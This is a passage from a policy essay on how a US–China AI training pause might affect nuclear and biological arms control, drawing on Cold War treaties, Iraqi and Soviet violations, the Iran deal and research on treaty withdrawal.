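The September summit in Washington does not seem to have led China and the US to bargain over their own nuclear weapons. Wu (2026) summarises both governments' statements after the summit in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, and the only nuclear item is a shared view that Iran should keep its promise not to develop nuclear weapons. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, which could help prevent a nuclear war, but it came out of separate military talks.

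The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that the leaders discussed nuclear weapons at their 80-minute three-way meeting in Shenzhen, apparently at Trump's insistence. It also reports that Trump has talked about "denuclearization" since his first term. That was years before anyone in government was discussing an AI dialogue with China. Three-way nuclear talks were a top priority of the trip, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says after talks with Xi and Putin a deal limiting nuclear* (2026). Many observers had not expected Trump to push for them (Höller, *Trump seeks nuclear cuts at summit with Putin and Xi*, 2026).

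According to the Arms Control Association, Trump told Fox News that morning that when he asked China to stop building weapons, the Chinese asked whether he would give up 2,000 of his. He said that would be hard to do. Xi's published remarks repeated China's support for abolishing nuclear weapons but left out its usual condition that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before it will negotiate. The omission could be an opening for negotiations, but it may not reflect a change in policy.

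AI did not replace the nuclear item either. The three-way declaration does not mention AI (Xinhua's *Full text* (2026)). President Vladimir Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply (Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)). The nuclear result was weak for reasons that long predate the AI talks.

In 2026 the AI talks and nuclear arms control proceeded in parallel, under different officials. A finance minister and a vice premier who mostly handles trade ran the AI talks. Arms control officials have therefore lost little time to AI so far, but arms control also gains less from the talks, since the officials who learn to trust each other over incident alerts are not the ones who would negotiate about warheads. The linkage Rand feared has come closest to happening in trade. Three days before the Shenzhen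 meetings, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent abroad, and Washington was also negotiating over tariffs and rare earths.

A pause would disrupt this arrangement because it would require inspections of secret sites, which Treasury officials could not design alone. Arms control specialists would have to join the talks, making both working relationships and disputes more likely to spread between the AI and nuclear negotiations.

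The two governments could test the piggyback argument more easily by building on the 2024 statement. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) suggests that nuclear-armed states formally commit to human control and hold technical talks on automatic "firebreaks", which would stop an AI system's actions from escalating towards nuclear use. Officials would then have to describe parts of their command systems to each other. If they refused to do even that, their general agreement about AI would be little evidence of their willingness to discuss arsenals.

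### From the test ban to the first arms limits

Optimists can point to a period when one agreement seemed to lead to another. In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. They agreed on a direct communications link the following June. In August 1963, with Britain, they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The NPT opened for signature in 1968, and in 1972 the superpowers signed their first limits on strategic missiles and missile defences.

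Negotiators finished the text of the test ban in less than two weeks because they left out the hardest parts. They set aside underground tests and the dispute over inspecting them. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had also wanted a non-aggression pact between the two military alliances, but the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, would not make the treaty depend on it. Khrushchev settled for a promise to discuss the idea.

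The test ban then helped later agreements. Each side had accepted that it could check the other by national technical means alone, and the 1972 agreements relied on the same principle. Negotiators also gained experience. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency worked on the test ban and then the NPT, and its director, Gerard Smith, led the American team in the missile talks. The clearest connection is Article VI of the NPT, which commits the parties to negotiate an end to the nuclear arms race. Countries without nuclear weapons had demanded this in return for giving up the option of building them. On the day the NPT opened for signature, President Lyndon Johnson announced that missile talks with Moscow would follow.

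All of these agreements had other causes too. Memories of the Cuban missile crisis made leaders in both countries more cautious. Reconnaissance satellites, which both sides had by the mid-1960s, let them count each other's missile silos. The Soviet Union also caught up, going from roughly 200 intercontinental missiles in 1964, far fewer than the United States had, to more than 1,000 by 1969. The 1972 freeze therefore did not make Soviet inferiority permanent, as a freeze in 1964 would have. Moscow had also fallen out with Beijing and had good reason to want calmer relations with the West.

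A sudden worsening of relations in 1968 helps separate the effect of the treaties from the effect of a general thaw. In August, seven weeks after the NPT signing ceremony, Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia. Johnson cancelled the summit meant to open the missile talks, which began only in November 1969, under Nixon. Whatever trust the test ban and the NPT had created was not enough to keep the talks on schedule. It did not disappear entirely, since the US Senate approved the NPT in March 1969 and both countries carried on with it. The superpowers had also negotiated most of the NPT while on opposite sides of the Vietnam War.

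The Soviet build-up may be the most useful part of this history today. China still has far fewer warheads than the United States or Russia, so its position looks more like the Soviet Union's in 1964 than in 1972. An AI pause would not change that. It might make Chinese leaders less worried that American AI will find their hidden missiles, and therefore less determined to build more, but that would be because the threat had changed, not because negotiators trusted each other.

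### Measuring each other's explosions

The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is a better case for technical cooperation, because it addressed a problem narrow enough to show whether cooperation helped. The two superpowers signed a treaty in 1974 limiting underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons and another in 1976 extending the limit to peaceful explosions, but neither took effect for well over a decade. American officials suspected that some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. They could not be sure from distant seismometers, because rock at the Soviet site carried shock waves differently from rock in Nevada.

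Washington thought its seismic estimates could be off by about a factor of two, so a lawful explosion of 150 kilotons could look like anything from 75 to 300. The Reagan administration preferred a method called CORRTEX, in which technicians lower a cable into a hole near the explosive. The shock wave crushes the cable, and electrical pulses measure how fast it shortens. A larger explosion crushes it faster. The administration thought this method was accurate to within about 30%, which would narrow the range to roughly 115 to 195 kilotons. Soviet officials thought seismometers were good enough and disliked having foreigners so close to a weapon test.

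The United States and the Soviet Union settled their argument over cable and seismic measurements by having each side use both methods on one of the other's nuclear tests. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American scientists measured a Soviet one near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 14 September. The governments then wrote new verification rules for the two treaties and signed them in June 1990. The rules allowed cable measurements for larger tests and let the host country fit equipment to keep the cable from picking up weapon secrets. The US Senate approved the treaties 98 to 0 that September, and they took effect in December, sixteen years after the first was signed.

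The political thaw was necessary. Neither government would have let the other's scientists near a test shaft in 1983, before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and signed the treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles with Ronald Reagan in December 1987. But the Americans still needed to learn how accurate their cable was in Soviet rock, and Soviet officials needed to see how much it revealed. The thaw also did not lead to a complete ban on tests, which the American government still did not want. The experiment seems to have mattered because both governments already wanted the treaties and disagreed mainly about how to verify compliance.

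The 1988 Joint Verification Experiment was directly useful only briefly, since the Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test in October 1990, before the new verification rules had taken effect. The personal connections lasted longer. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet scientists, became Russia's minister of atomic energy in 1992. Siegfried Hecker, then director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, has traced the later cooperation between American and Russian laboratories to contacts made during the experiment. That cooperation helped secure nuclear material after the Soviet Union broke up.

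In an AI version of the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, American and Chinese engineers could measure the same training run in each other's data centres, using each country's preferred sensors. They would learn which readings can distinguish permitted from forbidden work and which reveal too much. Any benefit to nuclear governance would depend on who took part. The contacts made in 1988 helped later nuclear cooperation because the same weapons scientists went on to protect plutonium. Engineers from chip companies would be unlikely to take on such work, so governments that wanted a nuclear benefit would have to include people from their weapons laboratories.

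### When one dispute holds up another

Issue linkage has hurt recent nuclear talks more than a shortage of technical ideas has, and all three of the largest nuclear powers have been responsible. The United States broke off its strategic stability dialogue with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. A year later Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, citing Western support for Ukraine. In January 2024 the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, rejected a US proposal to discuss nuclear arms separately from the war. Russia's refusals are Rand's main evidence that linkage can stop nuclear diplomacy. Also in 2024, China made its talks with Washington depend on Taiwan. In 2026 the Trump administration made new limits with Russia depend on including China.

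Russia's position also shows that a government can drop a linkage when it likes what is on offer. Moscow offered to keep the New START limits during the war in Ukraine. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) reports that Putin and Trump both raised Ukraine in the talks at Shenzhen, but the declaration did not mention it. Russia agreed to a nuclear dialogue anyway. Linkage therefore seems to be partly a real constraint and partly a convenient reason to refuse. A dialogue without a timetable is also much easier to separate from a war than a treaty is.

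Linking two issues sometimes helps negotiators reach agreement. In the talks that led to the 1972 agreements, the Soviet Union wanted to limit missile defences first, but the United States would not do so without limits on offensive missiles. In May 1971 they agreed to work on both, and a year later they signed agreements on both. This worked because each side got something it wanted.

An AI pause could do the same for warhead limits in some cases. Suppose the United States would gain more from warhead limits than from a pause, while China would gain from a pause but lose from stopping its nuclear build-up.

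| Agreement | Value to the United States | Value to China |
|---|---|---|
| AI pause | 1 | 3 |
| Warhead limits | 3 | −2 |
| Both together | 4 | 1 |

Suppose China and another nuclear power are negotiating an AI pause and limits on warheads. The pause is worth 3 to China, which would lose 2 by stopping its warhead build-up. If the countries negotiated the two agreements separately, they would sign only the pause, because China would refuse the limits. Both countries gain from the two agreements as a package, so linking them gets China to accept the limits. But if China would lose 4 by stopping its build-up, the package would be worth −1 to China. China would then reject it, and the pause would fail too.

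Washington would not know how much China would really lose by accepting the package. The package would be worth 4 to Washington, and the pause alone would be worth 1. If Washington could not return to the pause alone after a refusal, it would gain on average by insisting on the package whenever it put the chance of success above 25%. At a 30% chance, American negotiators might sensibly insist and still have a 70% chance of losing the pause. In practice, they might be able to return to the simpler agreement, but months of deadlock would make that harder.

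Tying warhead limits to an AI pause risks little, because nobody is close to agreeing on any. It is riskier for small nuclear agreements that governments could reach today, such as advance notice of missile launches or a better military hotline. If such an agreement benefited both China and the United States, they would sign it on its own. But if China refused to sign until the United States relaxed its chip controls, or the United States refused until China opened its data centres, the agreement would be held up by a dispute over AI that might never be settled. A pause would probably help nuclear bargaining most if governments negotiated these small agreements separately and considered a package only for large warhead reductions that have no other prospect of being agreed.

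### A council of two and talks among three

The MIRI draft's Executive Council would start with two members, the United States and China. This is reasonable for AI, since they have most of the leading companies and computing power. But Russia is at least equal to the United States in nuclear weapons and far ahead of China.

The council could strengthen the link between the United States and China, the weakest in three-way nuclear talks. The two countries have almost none of the treaties, inspections and shared vocabulary that Washington and Moscow have built up over decades. China has never let American inspectors count its nuclear weapons. If it let them into data centres, officials on both sides would gain practical experience with inspection notices, escorts, disputes and the protection of secrets, which they could use in later talks about missiles. The Arms Control Association reports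 that Chinese and American officials have met quietly this year on the sidelines of international meetings to discuss American claims that China has resumed nuclear testing. A permanent council might give such conversations a regular venue, though its members would have to avoid turning every nuclear complaint into an AI dispute.

Russia might not like being left out. Both Xi and Russian officials invoked the three countries' wartime alliance when describing the Shenzhen summit, which suggests that equal status matters a lot to Russia. It could demand a seat on the AI council as a condition for nuclear talks. The United States and China could accept, but then three governments would have to agree on every inspection. If each government independently had an 80% chance of accepting a proposal, two would agree 64% of the time and three about 51%. Russia could also use its vote to bargain over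 sanctions or Ukraine.

Keeping Russia out of the pause would give Russia another kind of leverage, because a pause works only if companies cannot move forbidden training to a country outside it. Russia has few advanced chips now, but it has plenty of electricity and remote land, and long experience of evading export controls. It could offer to host data centres, or promise not to in return for concessions. China would then have to choose between enforcing the pause and protecting its partnership with Russia. A quarrel between them could make China less willing to join nuclear talks with Russia, but it might also make China more eager to reach an understanding with the United States, as the Soviet Union was after its split with China.

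The Shenzhen summit offers a way round some of this. All three leaders discussed nuclear weapons there, but only Trump and Xi dealt with AI. Russia accepted that arrangement when the AI understanding was one vague sentence. To keep the arrangement under a binding pause, the council could give Russia the same inspection reports as other members without a veto, and the three governments could leave nuclear weapons to their separate dialogue. The five official nuclear powers already have a forum, the P5 process, but it has produced no tangible results on disarmament since 2010. Adding AI to it would raise the problems Rand describes and bring in Britain and France.

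### What any agreement would need

James Lewis has doubts about limits on AI-designed biological weapons and about AI agreements in general. At the end of August 2026, he set out what governments would need to reach such an agreement. They must see the same danger, as American and Soviet leaders did after the Cuban missile crisis, and agree that they have to act on it together. Few countries should take part, because each new participant makes agreement harder. For the same reason, Lewis would not start at the UN or give companies an equal role in the negotiations. He also thinks the leaders of the major nuclear powers have to support the agreement personally, and that it would have limited value without China.

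Lewis thought at the time that China and Russia were unwilling to discuss AI risks seriously, and that China believed it could manage them without a pause. Within a month, the September summit suggested that China was more willing to talk than Lewis had thought. China still seems to believe it can manage the risks without a pause, but Washington now takes the same view. Trump wants to keep the American lead, and in Shenzhen it was Xi who asked for cooperation on safety. The two countries have moved some way towards recognising a common danger, but they have not agreed that it requires limits.

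Nuclear arms control would need roughly the same conditions Lewis describes. If Washington and Beijing met them, nuclear talks would probably become easier even without an AI treaty, just as the thaw of the late 1980s helped several agreements at once. Historians might then credit the pause with nuclear progress that better relations had made possible. The pause itself would most plausibly help in the way a joint test did in 1988, by settling a question that goodwill alone could not settle.

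Lewis also warns that China might join AI talks to slow the United States down. In negotiations on conventional weapons, China took care to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. A compute threshold could do the same. In late 2024, a limit of 10^25 operations would have covered the largest American models but not China's DeepSeek-V3. The MIRI draft's lower limit would have covered both. A common nuclear ceiling at New START's level would be similarly one-sided, because China could more than double its arsenal and still be under it. If China accepted an AI limit that stopped its own companies, American negotiators would have some reason to think it might accept a nuclear limit that stopped its own build-up.

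## How cheating, unequal rights or collapse in one regime affects the rest

If a country cheated on an AI pause, used it to hold others back or withdrew from it, its partners might expect the same conduct under nuclear and biological agreements. Cheating, unequal treatment and withdrawal have all happened under earlier weapons agreements, so there is more historical evidence for this part of the argument than for most others.

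### Two secret programmes and one reform

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and let the IAEA inspect the nuclear material it declared, including at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Additional Protocol Adopted* recounts that Iraq hid a weapons programme there from the same inspectors, who discovered it only after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had been enriching uranium with calutrons, large electromagnetic machines that the United States gave up soon after the Second World War. Intelligence agencies had assumed they would spot any calutron project early because it needs so much electricity, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. They also thought nobody would use an obsolete method.

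Inspectors enforcing an AI pause would also rely partly on power use to detect large projects. A violator might do what Iraq did and use equipment that inspectors had stopped worrying about, such as older chips spread over several sites.

The IAEA reported Iraq's violation to its board in August 1991, and strengthening the inspection system took almost six years. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, trace how the agency's staff worked out which new checks they could already make and which needed new legal authority. The staff dropped some ideas, including verifying certain imports, and gave the board a draft in May 1996. Governments negotiated over it for a year and adopted it as the Additional Protocol on 15 May 1997. A country that accepts the protocol must declare much more, including some research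 and the manufacture of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can visit undeclared places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium.

The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program was only one cause of the Additional Protocol. In *Model Additional Protocol*, Rockwood, who negotiated the text for the International Atomic Energy Agency, dates its origins to before that discovery. *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, from the American government laboratory PNNL, names South Africa and North Korea as causes too. South Africa had built six bombs and dismantled them, so inspectors had to reconstruct its past production. North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match the inspectors' samples.

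The Soviet Union's violation of the BWC was larger and lasted longer. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the convention gave nobody the right to inspect the site. After Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989, the American and British governments raised his evidence with Soviet leaders in private, partly because they did not want to endanger their other agreements with Gorbachev. Russia admitted the programme in 1992 and agreed with both governments on visits to each other's sites, but the visits stopped within a few years and Russia never opened its military laboratories. BWC members did start to study inspections in 1991, which led to the protocol that the United States rejected ten years later.

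The two cases turned out differently largely because of who had cheated. Iraq had just lost a war, and no permanent member of the Security Council defended it. The Soviet Union had a veto there, and by the time Russia confessed, Western governments wanted its new president to succeed. The IAEA also had inspectors, a budget and legal agreements to build on, while BWC members would have had to create all of these. The nuclear remedy was also well suited to finding secret nuclear work, because particles of enriched uranium can stay on a wall for years and are hard to explain away at an undeclared site.

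The countries that pushed hardest for the Additional Protocol also had the least to lose from it. The five nuclear powers could choose how much of it to accept, although Rosenthal and colleagues record a dispute over what they should be required to do. Biological inspections, by contrast, would have exposed American laboratories and drug companies too. The American statement quoted by Dando and Whitby (2025) gave this risk as one reason for rejecting them.

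An AI violation could follow either course. Like the IAEA in 1991, the MIRI draft's technical body would already have inspectors whose powers governments could extend. If a small country hid a computing cluster, Washington and Beijing could agree to punish it and tighten the rules. If either Washington or Beijing cheated, the Executive Council could do nothing without the violator's consent. The other government would still have its own intelligence, but it might keep quiet to protect a trade deal or nuclear talks, much as Western leaders did in 1990. If AI diplomacy improved relations between the great powers, each might therefore become more reluctant to expose the other.

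How a violation of the AI treaty came to light would affect other treaties. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose governments think an inspection system is equally likely to be good, catching 80% of violations, or poor, catching 20%. If its inspectors find a hidden data centre, the chance that the system is good rises from 50% to 80%. If a defector reveals a data centre that the inspectors missed, that chance falls from 50% to 20%. The first discovery would help anyone arguing for inspections of biological laboratories, and the second would help their opponents.

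The lesson people draw from a case can change as new evidence emerges. UNIDIR's *After Non-Detection, What?*, written seven months after Saddam Hussein fell in 2003, describes how Iraq had been "Exhibit A" for people who thought intrusive inspections could not stop a determined cheat. The invading armies' failure to find significant evidence of banned weapons then put much of that argument in doubt.

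### The nuclear bargain

The NPT gives its members unequal rights by design. Only the five countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 may keep their weapons, and Article VI's promise to negotiate towards disarmament has no deadline.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which members had to decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, and the nuclear powers promised to conclude a test ban by 1996 and to make systematic efforts to reduce their arsenals. By agreeing to the extension, countries without nuclear weapons gave up their best means of pressing the nuclear powers to disarm. The test ban is still not in force, and the nuclear powers have not taken many of the further steps they agreed to in 2000 and 2010.

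The world has about 12,000 nuclear warheads, down from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s, and the five recognised nuclear powers can cite this cut in their defence. But most of it came from American and Russian decisions and agreements. All five are now modernising their forces, and China is rapidly expanding its own.

The 2026 review conference gave the complainants more grounds for complaint. The final draft would have reaffirmed commitments from 1995, 2000 and 2010, but IPS News (2026) reports that it weakened much of the earlier language on the nuclear powers' obligations. The Arms Control Association blames those five governments for the lack of meaningful new steps. According to NDTV, the disputed clause declared that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The draft would therefore have singled out one country without nuclear weapons while softening the commitments of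 the countries that have them.

This resentment can weaken inspections. Brazil has not accepted the Additional Protocol, and its 2008 defence strategy ruled out new restrictions until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. Hiroshima for Peace, a disarmament project, reports that Brazil also opposes making the protocol the standard for IAEA safeguards, because the protocol is voluntary. South Africa shares the complaint about disarmament, but it has accepted the protocol and wants every country to do the same, so inequality does not fully explain Brazil's refusal.

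Some dissatisfied countries have also made their own rules. By 2026, 101 states had signed or joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons (TPNW), according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026). These states have stayed in the NPT, but no nuclear power has joined the ban treaty.

### Would an AI pause be fairer?

An important difference between the MIRI draft and the NPT is that the draft's ceiling on new training also applies to the United States and China. Those two would give up the most, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the plan's drawbacks. But most existing models would stay in use, including many that exceed the ceiling. A country that had not trained a model above the ceiling by the starting date could not do so during the pause, a restriction that resembles the NPT's 1967 cut-off for recognized nuclear-weapon states.

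| | NPT | BWC | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | Five members may keep nuclear weapons | The same ban for everyone | The same ceiling on new training, but most existing models stay |
| Promised in return | Peaceful technology and negotiations on disarmament | Exchange of equipment and knowledge for peaceful uses | Security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses |
| Who decides | Members, usually by consensus | Members, usually by consensus | The United States and China, perhaps with others later |
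| Likely or existing complaint | The five have not disarmed | Export controls block peaceful trade | Two countries control the rules and the chips |

Free models would reduce this inequality. Anyone can download DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two of the models that Scher and colleagues place above the ceiling. A government with a modest, monitored data centre could run either, even though training gpt-oss-120B took about five times as many operations as the draft would allow. In the nuclear field, nobody gives away the restricted item.

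Control would be harder to share, because the draft offers Council membership to other countries with significant power or leverage over AI, which most countries lack. Members would also restrict chip exports to countries outside the agreement and could sanction them. A diplomat from Indonesia or Brazil might see this as a repeat of the NPT, with the leading powers deciding what everybody else may have. The same foreign ministries handle AI and nuclear weapons, so a government that felt unfairly treated over AI might be slower to accept new nuclear inspections.

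An AI pause could give countries without nuclear weapons a precedent for demanding more inspections of the nuclear powers. The NPT does not require the five nuclear powers to accept safeguards, although all have volunteered some civilian sites. Under MIRI's draft treaty, foreign inspectors would have a continuing right to enter the most valuable data centres in the United States and China. Countries without nuclear weapons could then ask why the same two governments will not open more of their uranium and plutonium plants.

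Much would depend on how the pause ended. Scher and colleagues want it to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, but they leave the exact conditions open. This seems similar to Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which leaves the timing of disarmament to the judgement of the nuclear powers. A fixed term would force the leading countries to win renewal. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that an approaching end date could give interested parties a chance to organise and influence the decision. That chance would benefit countries outside the Council, which gave up the same advantage in 1995 when the NPT was extended indefinitely.

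The BWC applies the same rules to all its members, but they still quarrel over access to technology. Article X promises the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes, while Article III bars exporting countries from helping anyone make a biological weapon. Since 1985, many exporters have coordinated their controls through the Australia Group, an informal group that some developing countries consider discriminatory. Those developing countries have often made progress on cooperation a condition for progress on compliance. The exporters say their controls stop few legitimate sales. Article X doesn't specify how much exchange is required, so neither side can show whether the promise has been kept.

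An AI pause treaty could include a more specific promise to developing countries. Setting aside 1% of the 20.2 million frontier chips that Epoch AI counted would give 100 countries about 2,000 chips each. This would cost about $6.3 billion at roughly $31,000 a chip, the price implied by the draft's figure for 16 H100s. Anyone could check whether the chips had arrived. If they had, BWC negotiators would have a model for a cooperation fund with specified amounts. If the leading countries broke the promise, developing countries would have another reason to distrust promises of biological cooperation.

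### The Iran deal and its aftermath

An agreement can also fail because a member leaves. In 2015 Iran agreed with the five permanent members of the Security Council, Germany and the European Union to limit its uranium enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits, but President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored the sanctions. From 2019 Iran exceeded the limits one after another.

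Critics predicted that the US withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal would do damage far beyond Iran. Preble (2018), in *Can America's Credibility Survive the Death of the Iran Nuclear Deal?*, argued that America had shown its negotiating partners that it couldn't be trusted. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state-run newspaper, had warned in 2017 that reneging after a change of government would undermine America's reputation as a major power. But five weeks after the withdrawal, North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, met Trump in Singapore to discuss his country's nuclear weapons. Those talks later failed over how much sanctions relief Kim should get for how much disarmament. Iran's experience may have made him want more in advance, but there is no good way to tell.

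Polls in Iran suggest that the American withdrawal from the nuclear deal mainly damaged trust in the countries that stayed. Before the withdrawal, 92% of Iranians had no confidence that the United States would meet its obligations, while 54% had confidence in the other powers, according to The Iran Primer's *Iranian Attitudes on Nuclear Deal*. IranPoll (2020) found that 73% lacked confidence in those powers by December 2019, up from 35% in 2016. Iranians had a practical reason for losing trust, because European governments had failed to protect Iran's trade from American sanctions. Good Authority's *Would Iranians welcome a new nuclear deal?* reports a smaller change on the broader question of whether concessions are worthwhile. The share who thought the deal showed they were not rose from 67% to 72% during 2018. In a 2021 poll, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs found signs of public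 resistance to talks about Iran's missiles, which the deal had not covered.

Distrust has since spread to the NPT. In November 2025 Iran ended an arrangement for restoring inspections, and in January 2026 the IAEA warned that without access it could not conclude that Iran's declared material remained in peaceful use. In September the agency's board voted to send the matter to the Security Council, and on 12 November Iran's Assembly of Experts, a senior clerical body, called on the authorities to consider leaving the NPT (Xinhua). Members of parliament have registered bills to leave, according to the Russian magazine *Profil*. AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that Iran has also told the agency it remains firmly committed to resuming safeguards once conditions allow. The 2018 withdrawal is not the only cause, since military attacks on Iran followed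 it, but it destroyed the arrangement that gave inspectors their best access to the country.

The Iran nuclear deal had weak political support in the United States from the start. In a 2015 survey cited in the Stimson Center's *An Acute Power Imbalance Helped Doom the Iran Nuclear Deal*, 33% of Americans approved of the deal and 45% disapproved. Barack Obama put it into effect without a vote of approval in Congress, and his successor didn't need a vote to leave it.

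### What research finds about reputation

A single case cannot show whether a broken agreement makes unrelated ones harder to reach. The best statistical evidence comes from *Damaged Relations* (Schmidt 2023), which uses UN records of 2,579 multilateral treaties from 1945 to 2010. It covers 222 cases in which a country was the first to leave a treaty while others stayed. It counts how often the remaining members later ratified other treaties that the leaver had already joined, and compares the change with the change among similar countries outside the abandoned treaty.

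The remaining members ratified 7.9% fewer such treaties over the seven years after the exit. Schmidt calculates that for a typical treaty with 25 members, this means about 339 ratifications instead of 368. Countries outside the treaty did not change their behaviour. If reputation alone explained the drop, they should have reacted too, because they could also see the exit. Schmidt concludes that governments respond mostly when a promise made to them is broken.

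Exits from security and economic treaties also reduced cooperation in other fields, and exits by major powers had larger effects. Both findings suggest that an American or Chinese departure from an AI pause would do more harm than the average exit. The evidence on security is thinner, because only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties. The effect across fields also weakens when Schmidt removes treaties that belong to several fields. The data exclude agreements that were never ratified as treaties, such as the Iran deal.

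A fall of 7.9% would matter for new agreements but hardly for the NPT or the BWC, which nearly every country has already joined. For example, if 100 members of a failed pause would otherwise have joined a BWC inspection protocol alongside the country that quit, about 92 might still do so. The collapse of a pause between only the United States and China would damage fewer relationships, but it would damage the one most important to three-way nuclear talks.

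Downs and Jones (2002) argue in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* that nearly every state has several reputations, which is a reason to expect less spillover. In their view, when a state breaks an agreement, other governments should trust it less only in agreements where the costs of compliance depend on the same factors, and which it values no more than the one it broke. If the United States left a pause because a discovery had made AI far more profitable, that would reveal little about its commitment to the NPT. But its departure would put every inspection agreement it had joined in doubt if the reason was a new president's dislike of foreign inspectors.

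Brewster adds that observers may attach a bad reputation to a government rather than its country, in which case the damage would fade after an election. But Schmidt finds little difference between treaty exits that were followed by a change of leader and those that were not. An autocracy may also go decades without a change of government.

Withdrawal can have useful effects as well. Schmidt (2024) argues in *Treaty withdrawal and the development of international law* that the remaining members tend to reform the treaty to keep cooperation going, although the dispute hinders negotiations elsewhere. Arias finds in *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* that public support for international agreements mostly survives an American exit, and considers a chain of withdrawals unlikely. An AI pause would be less resilient than the climate agreements in that research,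 because few members would stay in it if one of the two leading countries resumed training.

Concessions can also change what other states expect, even if everybody keeps their word. *Reputational Spillovers* (2026) models a party that bargains with two others, each of whom can see what it gives the other. In the model, the party cannot appear tough to one while yielding to the other. An American concession to China over chips might therefore encourage Russia to hold out for more on warheads.

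### Would China sign and cheat?

The most direct objection to a pause is that one of its two main parties would break it. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that American companies would obey a treaty because courts would enforce it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. Like James Lewis, they suspect that China wants an agreement in order to slow its rivals. They compare the expected cheating with Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and with Soviet violations during the Cold War. Instead of a treaty, they would deny China chips, software and cloud computing for as long as possible.

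They also think verification is close to impossible, since the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign without any change an inspector could see. That is a good objection to a treaty on how people use AI, but a pause like the one MIRI proposes would limit training.

Scher and colleagues expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips, so their draft treaty backs up declarations with inspections and each country's own intelligence. The Soviet biological programme is a strong warning against a ban without inspections, so it is weaker evidence against this draft.

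Dodge and Hochberg have better evidence on smuggling. Singapore charged three men in 2025 over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and at least eleven Chinese organisations had sought access to restricted chips through cloud services. Inspectors would have trouble finding chips that had already been smuggled. But strict export controls, the alternative, would require tracking the same chips without any right to inspect Chinese data centres.

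Dodge and Hochberg note that other governments knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to respond. Better inspection would not solve that problem. An American president who caught China cheating on an AI pause would have at least one simple remedy, resuming training. The threat to do so would deter small violations only if China believed it, and carrying it out would end the agreement.

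China would also have reason for distrust, since the United States might comply for a few years and then leave after an election, as it left the Iran deal. Monitoring data centres can't prevent that, but a long notice period would help. The NPT lets a member leave on three months' notice if it says that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. North Korea used this clause in 2003, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* notes that the UN still does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. The paper also cites a sample of 86 agreements in which a four-month notice period was shorter than most. A year's notice would give Chinese officials time to prepare for the end of the pause, and give both governments time to settle which inspections and nuclear talks should continue without it.

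## How a pause would change the threats themselves

If a pause kept AI from making nuclear and biological weapons easier to build or use, it could make the work of the regimes that govern those weapons easier, even without giving them new staff or methods. This benefit would be limited under the MIRI draft, which restricts training but leaves existing models in use. Enforcing a pause by sabotage or bombing could also create new nuclear dangers.

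### How much AI helps with biological weapons

AI models do very well on written tests of dangerous biology. In April 2025 SecureBio reported that OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of expert virologists on practical laboratory questions in their own specialities. A month later Anthropic released a model with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. OpenAI took similar precautions in July.

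Answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a fair measurement has to compare similar people working with and without AI. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a trial of this kind, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of tasks. About half of them could use AI models as well as the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did slightly better on most individual tasks. Taking the tasks together, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the range of uncertainty included no effect.

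In mid-2025, AI models could provide a lot of information about dangerous biology but gave beginners little measurable help with lab work. AI probably helps more now than the trial measured, because models have improved a lot since then and the trial did not test people who already had training.

### What a pause would stop and what would remain

A pause would stop companies from training more capable general models, including ones that could guide a beginner through months of laboratory work. It would not withdraw existing models, so any serious help they give with biological weapons would remain available. Scher and colleagues favor stopping early partly because, once a model can cause catastrophic harm, governments have to control its use as well as its training, which takes more invasive measures.

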